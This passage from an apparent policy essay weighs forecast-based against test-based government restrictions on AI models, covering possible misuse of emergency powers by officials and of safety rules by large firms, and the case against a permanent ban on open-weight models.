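Governments that act early have to rely on forecasts, which have a poor record. AISI underestimated the models that broke into Zero Energy, and anyone who had extrapolated from the April jump would have overestimated Mythos 5. If forecasts can be wrong in both directions, some rules based on them will hold back harmless models. Anthropic warned in June that applying the government's standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases.

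Officials can also misuse an emergency power. Earlier in 2026 the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove, citing Politico, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. These events don't prove the June order was a punishment, but a company about to sell shares to the public has a strong reason to please officials who can switch off its main product.

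The companies may also misuse the rules. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that large AI firms could use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that keep smaller rivals out.

These are good reasons to make restrictions depend on test results instead of forecasts. Governments still have to rely on forecasts to hire testers and pass emergency-powers laws, because both take too long to start after a dangerous model appears. If progress stalls, they will have paid for some testers with too little to do. A mistaken halt would cost more but last only 30 days.

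A permanent ban on open-weight models would be much harder to justify this way. Its harms would continue every year whether or not the forecast came true, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to smaller countries in case they lose access to American ones.
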